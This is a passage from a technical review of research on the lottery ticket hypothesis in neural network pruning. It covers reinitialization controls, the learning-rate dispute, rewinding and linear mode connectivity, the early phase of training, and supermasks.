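The main control keeps the mask but draws new random values for the weights. Frankle and Carbin did this three times for each ticket. The reinitialized networks learned more slowly as more weights were pruned, and their accuracy fell below the full network's when 21.1% of the weights remained, compared with 2.9% for the tickets. At 21%, the ticket reached its lowest validation loss 2.51 times as fast as the reinitialized version and was half a percentage point more accurate. The mask alone therefore does not explain the tickets' performance in LeNet.

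It is harder to say what makes the initial values special. In most layers, the weights that survived pruning had tended to start out large. But ranking the weights by initial size and removing the smallest before any training produced networks that did worse than winning tickets with new random values. Having initial values of about the right sizes is not enough either. When Frankle and Carbin drew new values for each layer from the distribution of the ticket's own initial values in that layer, the networks did little better than with ordinary reinitialization.

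The exact starting weights don't matter much, though. Adding random noise with half the standard deviation of the layer's initialization barely changed accuracy. With noise three times as large as the initialization, the tickets did worse but still beat the reinitialized networks. This comparison is imperfect because that much noise also makes the starting weights about three times as large. Tickets thus seem to train well from a fairly broad region of starting weights, which new random values usually miss.

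Frankle and Carbin also varied the size of the original network. At every size, the tickets' accuracy fell back to the full network's when about 9,000 to 15,000 weights remained. With the same number of weights remaining, tickets from larger networks were more accurate. The conjecture predicts this, since larger networks offer more subnetworks to choose from. But Frankle and Carbin point out another explanation: a larger network still has more neurons after pruning, so it can take sparse forms that a smaller one can't.

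### Convolutional networks on CIFAR-10

Conv-2, Conv-4 and Conv-6 are scaled-down VGG networks with two, four and six convolutional layers. Their tickets improved on the full networks by much more than LeNet's did.

| | Conv-2 | Conv-4 | Conv-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the full network | 4.3 million | 2.4 million | 1.7 million |
| Best speed-up (weights remaining) | 3.5× (8.8%) | 3.5× (9.2%) | 2.5× (15.1%) |
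| Best gain in test accuracy, in points (weights remaining) | 3.4 (4.6%) | 3.5 (11.1%) | 3.3 (26.4%) |

All three stayed above the full network's average accuracy as long as more than 2% of the weights remained. Random reinitialization again did worse under heavy pruning, but under light pruning it didn't hurt the accuracy of Conv-2 and Conv-4, and even improved it slightly.

Some of the gain probably comes from reduced overfitting. Dropout, which disables a random share of the neurons at each training step, also reduces overfitting. With dropout, the full Conv-6 reached 81.3% on the validation set, almost the same as the best ticket without it (81.5%). But tickets trained with dropout reached 84.8%, so dropout's effect can't account for all of the gain.

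For VGG-19 and ResNet-18, Frankle and Carbin ranked all the convolutional weights together instead of pruning every layer at the same rate. VGG-19's first layer has 1,728 weights and its largest has 2.35 million, so uniform pruning leaves the small layers as bottlenecks. With a single ranking, they found VGG-19 tickets with as little as 1.5% of the weights, compared with 6.9% for layer-by-layer pruning.

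At a learning rate of 0.1, the usual choice for VGG-19 and ResNet-18, neither network produced winning tickets, and subnetworks reset to their original initial values did no better than those given new random ones. At 0.01, VGG-19's subnetworks stayed within one percentage point of the full network's accuracy down to 3.5% of the weights, but they didn't match it and so weren't winning tickets. ResNet-18 did produce winning tickets at 0.01, but the best reached only 89.5% accuracy, while the full network trained at 0.1 reached 90.5%.

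Warmup closed the gap for VGG-19. Warming up to a learning rate of 0.1 over the first 10,000 iterations made the full network about one percentage point more accurate, and tickets with as few as 1.5% of the weights exceeded that accuracy. For ResNet-18, warmup helped only up to a learning rate of 0.03. At that rate, a ticket with 27.1% of the weights reached 90.5% accuracy, and winning tickets existed down to 11.8% of the weights. The warmup lasted 20,000 of the 30,000 iterations, so the learning rate reached its peak just as the schedule cut it tenfold. Frankle and Carbin found no settings that worked for ResNet-18 at a learning rate of 0.1, even with warmup.

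### The dispute over initialization

*Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, which appeared at the same conference, reported that pruned networks can train well from new random values. If this holds in general, the original values offer no special advantage, and pruning is useful only for finding a good architecture.

The paper tests the lottery ticket result directly by pruning individual weights in one step, then training the remaining weights from either their original values or new random ones, at two learning rates. The figures below are average CIFAR-10 accuracies over five runs.

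| Network, share removed | Learning rate | Full network | Original values | New random values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, 80% | 0.1 | 93.76 | 93.74 | 93.72 |
| VGG-16, 80% | 0.01 | 92.69 | 92.75 | 92.07 |
| VGG-16, 95% | 0.1 | 93.76 | 93.18 | 93.05 |
| VGG-16, 95% | 0.01 | 92.69 | 92.58 | 91.83 |
| ResNet-50, 80% | 0.1 | 93.48 | 91.83 | 91.69 |
| ResNet-50, 80% | 0.01 | 91.06 | 90.92 | 89.71 |
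| ResNet-50, 95% | 0.1 | 93.48 | 88.75 | 88.59 |
| ResNet-50, 95% | 0.01 | 91.06 | 87.76 | 87.20 |

At a learning rate of 0.01, the original values beat new random values by 0.6 to 1.2 points, but at a rate of 0.1 the two never differ by more than 0.16 points. The higher rate is also better, since new random values at 0.1 beat the original values at 0.01 in all four cases. *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* suggests that a low learning rate leaves the trained weights close to where they started, so the original values have more influence on the result.

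Random starts don't always succeed at 0.1, however. The pruned ResNet-50 falls well short of the full network from either start, by almost five points when 95% of the weights are removed. The claim that a pruned network can match the full one from random values holds for VGG at moderate sparsity, but much less well for ResNet.

Frankle and Carbin replied in the final version of their paper. They confirmed that VGG-19 with up to 80% of its weights removed trains as well from new random values as from the original ones, and attributed this to the network having far more weights than it needs. They argued that initialization matters once more than 80% of the weights are removed. Their VGG-19 tickets remained accurate with 98.5% of the weights removed, while reinitialized versions of the same size were much less accurate.

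Frankle and Carbin are right in their reply that the original values matter at extreme sparsity, but they put the threshold too low. They wrote that their critics had no data beyond 80% sparsity, yet the published version of *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* includes a VGG-19 with 95% of its convolutional weights removed. Trained from new random values, it reached 93.21% accuracy with the usual number of epochs and 93.63% with longer training, compared with 93.50% for the full network. So for this network, the original values become necessary only past 95% sparsity. The tickets at 98.5% sparsity also depended on warmup. Without it, the original values gave no advantage at a learning rate of 0.1.

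Later work has disputed the other main conclusion of *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, that after whole filters are pruned, training from scratch is at least as good as fine-tuning the trained weights. *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) attributes that result to a poor learning-rate schedule for fine-tuning, and reports the opposite with a better one. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) also found fine-tuning generally better, significantly so on ImageNet. Trained values are therefore often worth keeping, but these results don't show whether the original random values are too.

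### Learning rate, epochs and architecture

Two studies from 2021 looked more closely at when tickets appear. Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-20, essentially the network that Frankle and Carbin call Resnet-18, on CIFAR-10. At a learning rate of 0.01, the full network reached 89.62% accuracy, and a ticket with 38% of the weights reached 90.04%. At 0.1, the full network reached 91.7%. Tickets did about as well as reinitialized networks at that rate, and neither matched the full network at any useful sparsity.

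To explain this, Liu and colleagues compared the largest 10% of weights in each layer at initialization with the largest 10% after training. If training had erased the initial order, about 10% of the first group would also be in the second by chance. The overlap was notably higher at a learning rate of 0.01 than at 0.1. They conclude that winning tickets depend on initially large weights staying large, which they regard as a symptom of a network that hasn't trained properly.

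The correlation is real, but large initial weights staying large can't fully explain winning tickets. If it did, ranking the weights before training should have found the tickets, but for LeNet this worked worse than choosing weights at random. VGG-19 is also evidence against the view that tickets appear only when the full network is trained poorly, since warmup improved the full network and still produced tickets.

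In *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets*, Ma, Yuan and colleagues proposed a stricter definition of a winning ticket. The ticket has to match the full network at the full network's best learning rate, with enough epochs to train it well. It must also clearly beat both the same mask with new random values, at any learning rate, and a small dense network with the same number of weights. On CIFAR-10, "match" means within 0.5 percentage points and "clearly beat" means by more than 0.5. They call a subnetwork a jackpot ticket if it meets all these conditions. A secondary prize ticket only has to match a full network trained at the same, possibly poor, learning rate.

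The number of epochs makes a visible difference. At a learning rate of 0.005, with 8.6% of ResNet-20's weights remaining, Ma and colleagues give these accuracies:

| Epochs | Full network | Ticket | New random values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 (as in the original experiments) | 88.0% | 87.1% | 80.3% |
| 160 | 89.6% | 87.4% | 82.9% |

Longer training helps the full network more than the ticket, so the gap between them grows from 0.9 points to 2.2. The 89.6% target is also low, because the full network reaches 92.3% at a learning rate of 0.1. But after 160 epochs the ticket is still 4.5 points better than the reinitialized network, so the original values clearly help in this setting, though not enough to match the full network.

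Ma and colleagues found no clear jackpot tickets in networks from ResNet-20 to ResNet-50, and only one borderline case, a MobileNet with 83.2% of its weights removed. VGG-16 failed for the opposite reason to ResNet-20. Its pruned version matched the full network, but it also did so when training started from random values. Secondary prizes were common on small datasets, and appeared at higher sparsity in larger networks. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 produced no clear tickets of either kind on ImageNet.

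Architecture also affects which method works. Ma and colleagues took a ResNet-32 and removed its shortcuts, leaving everything else the same. With 94.5% of the weights pruned, the accuracies from the original initial values were:

| | Iterative, rate 0.01 | Iterative, rate 0.1 | One-shot, rate 0.01 | One-shot, rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With shortcuts | 92.9% | 91.4% | 91.8% | 91.6% |
| Without shortcuts | 89.4% | 89.6% | 89.7% | 90.7% |

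Iterative pruning with a low learning rate works best for networks with shortcut connections, while one-shot pruning with a high learning rate works best for networks without them. Ma and colleagues conjecture that shortcuts smooth the loss surface, so that training with small steps no longer gets stuck in poor minima.

The original hypothesis therefore holds for small networks and for some larger ones with careful settings, but not in general. *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022) says that winning tickets are not known to exist in general at random initialization. They do exist after a short period of ordinary training, so later work mostly uses rewinding. Frankle and Carbin's project summary also says that tickets exist at initialization in small networks and early in training in larger ones.

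*Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues, 2026), a recent replication, adds a transformer to the comparison. It ran 20 rounds of pruning on a ResNet-18, a VGG-11 and a small vision transformer, all trained on CIFAR-10, in both ordinary and Bayesian versions. In the Bayesian versions, each weight is a probability distribution. In the two convolutional networks, starting from new random values gave almost as high an accuracy as starting from the original ones. In the transformer, new values did much worse, and only the original mask with the original values did well. Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks have a built-in bias towards image data, which a transformer has to learn. The error bars reflect repeated predictions by the same trained Bayesian models, not repeated training, so small differences between the curves mean little.

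### What a ticket says about importance

LeNet's tickets are good evidence that importance is unequal, at least between groups of weights. About 96% of the weights can be removed, and the rest can still learn the task from the start. Pruning left each neuron with a similar share of its incoming connections, but under Adam, the optimizer in the main LeNet experiments, some inputs and neurons kept far more of their outgoing connections than others. Some of this inequality comes from the dataset. Frankle and Carbin note that it is unsurprising for MNIST, where the digits are centred and the pixels near the edge carry little information.

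But a mask doesn't rank the weights it keeps. All 9,500 of LeNet's surviving weights have the same entry, 1, and the ticket's accuracy is measured for all of them together. Swapping one of them for a weight that was only just pruned might make no difference, and the experiments wouldn't detect it if it did.

Iterative pruning produces a rough order, since a weight removed in round 2 ranked below one removed in round 12. The experiments test that order by repeatedly removing the lowest-ranked weights and checking that the rest still train. They don't test the order within the final ticket, so they don't show whether its largest weight matters more than its smallest. Like other pruning results, they also don't show which weights a trained network is using, because every round involves retraining.

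It is also unclear how much a ticket's success depends on which weights it contains. Kuhn and colleagues randomly shuffled the masks within each layer, preserving only the number of weights kept in each layer. In ResNet-18 and VGG-11, the shuffled masks performed almost as well as the real ones. When they gave every layer the same sparsity, the advantage disappeared. Much of the useful information in those masks was apparently how many weights to keep in each layer, which can be specified without ranking individual weights. In the transformer, however, shuffling within layers was as harmful as any other change.

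Even where the positions matter, they may matter only relative to a particular set of starting values. Adnan and colleagues argue that a mask fails with new random values because it no longer lines up with the solution those values lead to, and reordering the mask to match recovers part of the lost accuracy. On that account, the reinitialization experiments show that the mask and the values have to fit each other, not that the original values were unusually good. The weight at a given position may then be important in one run but not especially important in the next.

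## Why larger networks need weights from early in training

At its usual learning rate of 0.1, ResNet-20 produced no winning tickets when the weights that survived pruning were reset to their initial values. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) found that a method they call rewinding fixes this. It resets the surviving weights to their values from shortly after training began.

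### Rewinding

Frankle and colleagues change only the reset step of iterative magnitude pruning. They first train the full network for k steps and save its weights. After each round of pruning, they reset the surviving weights to these saved values instead of the initial ones. With k = 0, this is the original method. With k = 500, a surviving weight that starts at 0.02, reaches 0.15 at step 500 and ends at 0.9 is reset to 0.15. Because the starting values are no longer random, they stop using the term "winning ticket" and call a subnetwork "matching" if it reaches the full network's accuracy.

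The first 500 of ResNet-20's 63,000 training steps are surprisingly important. Frankle and colleagues explain this in terms of the noise in training.

### Testing whether noise changes the outcome

Besides the random order of the examples, training on images usually involves random flips and crops. To find out whether this noise affects where training ends up, Frankle and colleagues take a network at step k, make two copies and train both to the end with different noise. They then blend the two results. If the final weights are W₁ and W₂, a blend has the weights αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, and as α goes from 0 to 1 it moves along the straight line between the two networks. With E for the error, the share of images that a network misclassifies,

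error barrier = highest E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) along the line − average of E(W₁) and E(W₂)

If the two copies have errors of 8% and 9% and the worst blend has an error of 30%, the barrier is 21.5 percentage points.

A barrier can arise even between two perfect solutions. Suppose a network with two weights, a and b, outputs a × b × input, and should output 1 when the input is 1. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both do this exactly, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), outputs 0 for every input.

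Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is about zero. (A mode is a low-error solution.) Frankle and colleagues call a network stable at step k if copies trained from that step are linearly mode connected, which in practice means a barrier below 2 points. They check 30 positions along each line and average over nine pairs of runs. Requiring a straight path makes the definition demanding, since earlier work had found curved low-error paths between separately trained networks. *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) still analyses tickets by testing for linear mode connectivity.

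### When networks become stable

| Network (fraction remaining after pruning) | Full network stable from | Pruned network stable from | Accuracy lost by pruned network reset to step 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (3.5%) | initialization | initialization | 0.1 points |
| ResNet-20 (16.8%) | step 2,000 (3% of training) | step 500 (0.8%) | 3.2 points |
| VGG-16 (1.5%) | step 1,000 (1.6%) | step 1,000 (1.6%) | 2.8 points |
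| ResNet-50 (30%) | epoch 18 (20%) | epoch 5 (5.6%) | 2.4 points |
| Inception-v3 (30%) | epoch 28 (16%) | epoch 6 (3.5%) | 2.4 points |

The first two networks after LeNet were trained on CIFAR-10, and the last two, including the image classifier Inception-v3, were trained on ImageNet. Apart from LeNet, none of the full networks is stable at initialization. Averaging the weights of two copies trained from the same random weights gives a network whose error is as high as random guessing. These networks become stable early in training. When the full ResNet-20 becomes stable, it still misclassifies about 25% of test images, compared with 8.3% at the end of training.

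Copies made later also have fewer steps left to drift apart, which might have explained the result. To test this, Frankle and colleagues restarted the learning-rate schedule and gave every pair of copies the full number of steps. The barriers for ResNet-20 and VGG-16 were indistinguishable from the earlier ones. The ImageNet figures are a little less certain because they rely on test error. When measured on training data, ResNet-50 becomes stable later, and Inception-v3 doesn't become stable at any of the steps tested.

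Stability also predicts which heavily pruned networks reach full accuracy. The pruned LeNet is stable and reaches full accuracy when trained from step 0. The same is true of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 when they are trained with a low learning rate or with warmup. The standard versions of these two networks are unstable and fall short of full accuracy from step 0, but when rewound to later steps, they start to reach it at about the point where they become stable. This explains much of the earlier dispute over learning rates, because the settings that Frankle and Carbin needed to find tickets are the ones that make training stable from the start.

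Stability seems necessary for a pruned network to match the full network's accuracy at high sparsity, but it isn't sufficient. With more than 80% of its weights remaining, ResNet-20 matches even with a random mask, and stability isn't needed. In LeNet, error rises only slightly along the line between two trained copies of a randomly masked network, yet these networks are 1.6 points less accurate than the full one.

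It could also be a by-product of whatever makes a subnetwork good. Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, tested this by leaving the starting weights alone and reducing the noise instead. A larger batch averages the gradient over more examples, so each step is less random. With the usual batch of 128, ResNet-20 reset to initialization did no better than a reinitialized network. With batches of 1,024 or 2,048 it did clearly better, and around 512 the result depended on warmup. They also ran the reverse experiment on Conv-4, which normally yields tickets from initialization, and found none when they used small batches and strong weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero).

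This is good evidence that stability is a cause, and that it depends on the training procedure as much as on the network. It doesn't show that large batches can replace rewinding in practice. Maene and colleagues changed the batch size without retuning the other settings, and the resulting networks were not competitive with rewound ones.

### What changes in the first 2,000 steps

*The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (Frankle, Schwab and Morcos, 2020) reports that ResNet-20 with 16.8% of its weights remaining matches the full network when those weights are rewound to their values from step 500 or later. Rewinding to steps after 2,000 brings almost no further gain.

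During the first ten steps of training, the gradients are very large and many weights change sign. The gradients shrink to a minimum around step 200 and level off by step 500. Accuracy is 55% after about 400 steps and close to 80% by step 2,000.

To find out which of these changes matter, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos took pruned networks at step 500 or 2,000, altered the weights in a particular way, and resumed training.

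One experiment combined each weight's sign from one point in training with its magnitude from another. Networks with signs from step 500 and initial magnitudes did no better than networks with the initial weights. Networks with magnitudes from step 500 and initial signs did substantially better, though not as well as networks with the intact step-500 weights. The change in magnitudes up to step 500 therefore matters more than the change in signs, contrary to a result for small networks in which the signs alone were enough. When the signs and magnitudes came from step 2,000 instead, the two combinations performed about equally, although only 9% of signs had changed since step 500.

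Randomly shuffling the weights within each layer keeps the layer's distribution of values but changes which connection has which value. This eliminated the benefit of rewinding at both step 500 and step 2,000. Shuffling only within each filter did slightly less damage, but it also moved the weights less. Shuffling only weights of the same sign helped in some cases, particularly within filters.

At step 500, the benefit disappeared once the random noise added to the weights reached between half and one standard deviation of the layer's initialization. At step 2,000, the networks tolerated noise of one standard deviation well and kept some benefit at two.

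Much of the damage from the first two tests may come from how far the weights moved. Across all the tests, the size of the disturbance correlated with accuracy at −0.67 for step 500 and −0.73 for step 2,000, so it accounts for about half of the variation. The mixtures of signs and magnitudes fit this pattern worst because they disturbed the weights by similar amounts but gave quite different accuracies.

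Of these tests, the sign swap is the most informative about importance rankings. Giving the step-500 weights their initial signs but keeping their magnitudes leaves a ranking by magnitude unchanged, yet the network trains less well. The order of the magnitudes therefore captures only part of what the early steps add.

The early phase also depends little on the task's labels. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos first trained the full network to recognize how many quarter turns an image had been rotated, then used the resulting weights as the starting point for pruning. Forty epochs of this training worked about as well as 500 steps (1.25 epochs) of ordinary training, as did 40 epochs on blurred images with correct labels. Training on random labels gave no benefit and did harm if it went on for long. Rotation training also gave no improvement over the initial weights when it was applied to a ResNet-20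 that had already been pruned.

### How a mask leads back to a good solution

Rewinding combines a mask from the end of training with weights from near the beginning. *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Paul, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses regions of low error to explain why the two work together.

Setting a trained network's smallest weights to zero often moves it out of its low-error region. The mask then keeps those weights at zero during further training. If some networks with those weights at zero still lie in the original region, a good sparse solution exists there. Paul and colleagues found that, at higher sparsities, the solutions from two successive pruning rounds are linearly mode connected if and only if they match the full network's accuracy.

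Training may not find a good solution even if one exists. Applying the new mask disturbs the rewound weights by setting some of them to zero. When Paul and colleagues replaced that disturbance with a random one of the same size, training still returned to the same region, as long as rewinding was late enough to give matching networks. On this account, a stable network returns to the same region when trained after pruning, while an unstable one ends up elsewhere.

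The experiments also explain why the smallest weights are good ones to remove. Removing them moves the network in a direction in which error rises slowly, and more slowly than when random weights are removed. Optimal Brain Damage measures curvature to find weights whose removal has this effect, and magnitude pruning achieves part of the effect without measuring curvature.

### Do tickets only relearn the old solution?

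In *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2022) object that if training a ticket leads back to a region the dense (unpruned) network has already found, the ticket looks less like a lucky draw at initialization and more like a way to return to that region.

Evci and colleagues first examined gradient flow, the squared length of the gradient, which indicates how much the loss will fall in one small step. Sparse networks often start with very little gradient flow. Standard initialization sets the size of the weights as if every neuron had all of its inputs, so when most inputs are missing, the signal fades from layer to layer. Evci and colleagues instead scaled each neuron's initial weights to the number of inputs it actually had. This raised the ImageNet accuracy of a VGG-16 with 80% of its weights removed from 51.8% to 62.5%. It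 made no difference to the final accuracy of ResNet-50, where batch normalization keeps the signal at a steady size.

Evci and colleagues found that tickets had poor gradient flow, both at the start and early in training, so the tickets' original values don't make them train well by improving gradient flow.

One experiment compared trained tickets with the pruned network that had supplied the mask. It used LeNet-5 (a small convolutional network) on MNIST with 95% of the weights removed, and a rewound ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 80% removed. Each network was trained five times from the ticket's starting weights and five times from new random weights under the same mask.

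| | LeNet-5, ticket | LeNet-5, random values | ResNet-50, ticket | ResNet-50, random values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the pruned network before training | 13.6 | 17.5 | 147 | 200 |
| Distance after training | 8.0 | 25.6 | 39 | 216 |
| Predictions that differ from the pruned network's | 0.9% | 2.8% | 9.4% | 20.3% |

The tickets start somewhat closer to the pruned network and end up far closer, with no barrier on the line between them. The randomly started networks move away from the pruned network, and a barrier separates them from it. The tickets also make unusually similar predictions. Two ResNet-50s pruned from different random starts disagree on about 16% of images, much more than a ticket and the pruned network it came from. Averaging the predictions of five tickets therefore adds only about half a point of accuracy, while averaging those of five separately pruned networks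 adds about two.

Similarity alone doesn't prove that tickets succeed *because* they return to the old solution, since stable training might produce both. Maene and colleagues therefore tried to block the return. They added a penalty to the loss:

penalty = 2 × average of (cosine similarity to each earlier solution)²

Cosine similarity is 1 for weights that point in the same direction, −1 for weights that point in opposite directions, and 0 for unrelated weights, so the penalty pushes the weights in each round away from all earlier solutions. With the penalty, ResNet-20 no longer produced tickets, and its accuracy fell to the level of reinitialized networks. The penalty didn't noticeably affect the reinitialized networks. When the penalty covered only the most recent solution, the network returned to the solution before that one.

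The control is weaker than it looks because reinitialized networks end up nearly unrelated to the earlier solutions anyway, so the penalty barely constrains them. The control therefore can't show how much such a penalty would hurt a network that starts near those solutions, whatever the reason for that network's success. But the opposite experiment supports the same conclusion. Adding a term that pulled the network towards earlier solutions let it find tickets under noisy training, where it otherwise found none, although they were not as good as those from rewinding.

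Maene and colleagues conclude that iterative magnitude pruning could not have found its tickets without first training the dense network. They limit this conclusion to that method's tickets and allow that other methods might find different ones.

Studies disagree somewhat about how close the return is. Evci and colleagues place the ticket and the pruned network in the same basin, a connected region of low error. Maene and colleagues found barriers between successive rounds at very low and very high sparsity. On ImageNet, Paul and colleagues found that each matching solution connects to the next, but a barrier separates the first from the last. Adnan and colleagues argue that some of these barriers are an artefact of blending. Neuron outputs vary less in a blend of two networks than in either original, which by itself raises the error. After correcting for this, they found only a small barrier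 between the dense network and its tickets, at up to 90% sparsity. The low-error regions may therefore be better connected than the uncorrected test indicates.

### What survives of the original claim

Sparse networks that can train alone to full accuracy exist very early in training, before the full network performs well. This is true for ResNet-50 on ImageNet as well as for small networks. They exist at random initialization only where training is stable from the start. The idea that they can be found without training a dense network has the least support.

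Some of that hope remains, because a brief period of dense training may be enough. In *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, Arora and Teuscher (2025) trained a dense ResNet-20 for 3,000 steps and froze its weights. They gave every weight a probability of being kept and adjusted these probabilities by gradient descent until the pruned network's outputs resembled those of the frozen dense one. They then kept the weights with the highest probabilities and trained them.

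With 1.44% of the weights remaining, Arora and Teuscher's method reached 80.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after a total of 320 epochs. Pruning with rewinding reached 80.9% but took 3,058 epochs. So a mask about as good as the usual one can come from a network that has completed less than 5% of its training. But both results are roughly eleven points below a full ResNet-20, so neither network is a ticket in the original sense. The method's advantage over rewinding is clearest at such extreme sparsities.

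The results also support choosing the weights jointly instead of scoring them one at a time. SNIP, which ranks weights by |gradient × weight| before training, reached only 67.7% at the same sparsity. Some of that gap must come from timing, since SNIP ranked the weights at initialization and the joint search began 3,000 steps later.

Another option is to let the mask change during training. Evci and colleagues tested RigL, a method that starts with a random sparse network and periodically replaces its smallest weights with new connections that have large gradients. At 80% sparsity on ImageNet, ResNet-50 reached 74.4% accuracy with RigL, compared with 70.6% for a fixed random mask and 75.75% for a rewound ticket. The dense network reached 76.75%. RigL needs no dense training, but using it means giving up the idea that the right subnetwork was there from the beginning.

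A mask may also be able to lead to more than one solution. When Adnan and colleagues reordered a mask to fit a network with a different initialization, the resulting networks disagreed with one another on 10.7% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 3.5% for ordinary tickets. They were less accurate individually (89.4% against 91.2%), but averaging five of them gave slightly better accuracy than averaging five tickets. The method still requires dense training, because Adnan and colleagues had to train the second network in full to work out the reordering. It also still requires rewinding, because the reordered mask worked badly from the second network's initial weights and improved as they rewound to later points, up to a plateau.

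There is less evidence on transformers. *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025) reports that researchers found tickets in transformers by resetting weights to their values from several iterations into training, but the work it cites is from 2020. Maene and colleagues cite another 2020 study that found tickets in BERT without rewinding. BERT had already been trained on a large amount of text, so the weights it started from were far from random, and the rotation experiments suggest that such pre-training can replace the early steps of training. Kuhn and colleagues' small vision transformer also did well without rewinding, but only on CIFAR-10. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) still describes rewinding to an early epoch as the way to get more stable tickets in deeper networks.

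### A stable outcome is not a stable ranking

The stability test doesn't compare individual weights, so two networks can pass it even if their weights have opposite importance rankings. These results therefore don't show that the important weights are settled by step 2,000.

With the earlier loss (a + b − 2)², one copy might end with a = 1.9 and b = 0.1, and the other with a = 0.1 and b = 1.9. At every point on the line between them, a + b is 2 and the loss is zero, so there is no barrier. But ranking the weights by magnitude puts a first in one copy and b first in the other, so masks that keep only the top weight have no weights in common.

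Two copies of a network can end up far apart even if they separate only when the full network becomes stable. Frankle and colleagues measured the distance between such copies at the end of training. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, it is more than half the distance the network travels during all of training. For Inception-v3 it is about half, and for ResNet-50 about a quarter. ResNet-20 and VGG-16 are also still closer to their initial weights than to their final ones when they become stable, so most of their movement is yet to come.

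The distance a network's weights move during training doesn't show how much their ranking changes, since doubling every weight would move the network a long way without changing the order. Pruning at the rewinding point gives more direct evidence. Paul and colleagues note that removing the smallest weights at that point leads to higher error than using the mask from the end of training. If the two rankings were nearly the same, the error should be similar. The result therefore suggests that the rankings differ, although some of the gap could come from pruning without the usual rounds of retraining.

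Retraining also changes the bottom of the ranking. Paul and colleagues found that after each round of pruning, retraining with rewinding produces new small weights, which the next round can remove. Fine-tuning at a low learning rate produces far fewer, and it fails at sparsities where rewinding succeeds. Iterative pruning thus works partly because some surviving weights shrink and become the lowest-ranked. A mask may still settle early while the weights keep changing, but showing that requires comparing the masks directly.

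## Whether the important subset is unique

A ranking of individual weights is informative only if it matters which weights are at the top. Finding a winning ticket doesn't show that it matters, because the network might contain many subsets of the same size that train equally well. If so, a high rank shows only that a weight belongs to one good subset, and the weight could rank lower in another run without either ranking being wrong.

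### Other rules for choosing a mask

Iterative magnitude pruning keeps the weights that are largest in magnitude at the end of training. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) compared this rule with eight others on LeNet, Conv-2, Conv-4 and Conv-6. One of the eight picks weights at random, and the rest score each weight by its initial value, its final value or both. An example with three invented weights shows how much the choice of rule can change the ranking.

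| Weight, initial → final | Final magnitude | Increase in magnitude | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 → 0.55 | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 → 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 → −0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |

Ranking by increase in magnitude worked as well as ranking by final magnitude, and slightly better in Conv-2 and Conv-4. Ranking by how far weights moved also gave subnetworks that could match or beat the full network, as did a rule that favoured weights that were large at both the start and end of training. Reversing a good rule, such as by keeping the smallest final weights, did worse than choosing weights at random.

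So the choice of weights matters, but several rules for choosing them work well. The resulting masks may still overlap a lot, since a weight that grows a great deal usually ends up large, but accuracy alone doesn't measure how much.

### Zeros and signs

Pruning sets a weight to zero and also stops it from training. To separate the two effects, Zhou and colleagues froze the pruned weights at their initial values instead of at zero. The networks did significantly worse than those with zeroed weights, except under heavy pruning, where zeroing leaves many dead connections.

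Their explanation is that magnitude pruning tends to remove weights that training was already shrinking, so setting them to zero continues a change that training had begun. They tested this by zeroing only the pruned weights that had shrunk and freezing the other pruned weights at their initial values. This matched ordinary pruning when they removed few weights and beat it when they removed many. Zeroing the same number of pruned weights at random did clearly worse, and zeroing the ones that had grown did worse still.

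A low rank therefore suggests that zero is a good value for a weight. It doesn't mean that any value would work, because the same low-ranked weights hurt performance when they stayed at their random starting values.

Zhou and colleagues also kept the mask and changed the starting values of the surviving weights. They tried new random values, a reshuffling of the original values within each layer, and a single constant per layer with a plus or minus sign. All three did worse than the original values. But when every weight kept its original sign, the reshuffled values and the constants did about as well as the originals. With constants, all the surviving weights in a layer start at the same magnitude, so these tickets don't need their weights to start in any particular order of size. (In the later tests on ResNet-20, signs alone were not enough.)

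### Masks that make an untrained network accurate

If masking achieves part of what training does, it should improve the accuracy of an untrained network. An untrained LeNet classifies about 10% of MNIST digits correctly, the same as random guessing. Zhou and colleagues made a mask that kept the weights that were largest after training, applied it to the initial values, and got nearly 40%. Their best simple rule kept weights that ended large and had the same sign as at the start. Accuracy under this rule was 79% with the original initial values and 86% with constants of the same sign. They call masks that improve an untrained network in this way supermasks.

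These masks come from a trained network, so they already contain some of what it learned. Zhou and colleagues then trained masks directly. They gave every weight a probability of being kept and adjusted the probabilities by gradient descent, while the weights stayed fixed. In another version, they scaled up the weights in each layer to make up for the missing ones. The table shows test accuracies with signed constants as the weights.

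| Network | Mask from the best simple rule | Trained mask | Trained mask with rescaling | Full network with trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 86.3% | 96.4% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| Conv-2 | 37.4% | 66.3% | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| Conv-4 | 39.7% | 66.2% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| Conv-6 | 41.0% | 65.4% | 76.5% | 78.3% |

The mask figures are for whichever pruning level worked best, so they slightly overstate how well the masks perform. Even so, in all four networks, choosing among fixed random connections comes within three points of training the weights.

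### Strong lottery tickets and edge-popup

A strong lottery ticket is a subnetwork that is accurate at its random initial values, with no training of the weights. Zhou and colleagues' method draws a new random subnetwork at every step, which makes the gradient estimates noisy. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, dropped the sampling. Their algorithm, edge-popup, works on networks as large as those used for ImageNet. (An edge is a connection between two neurons.)

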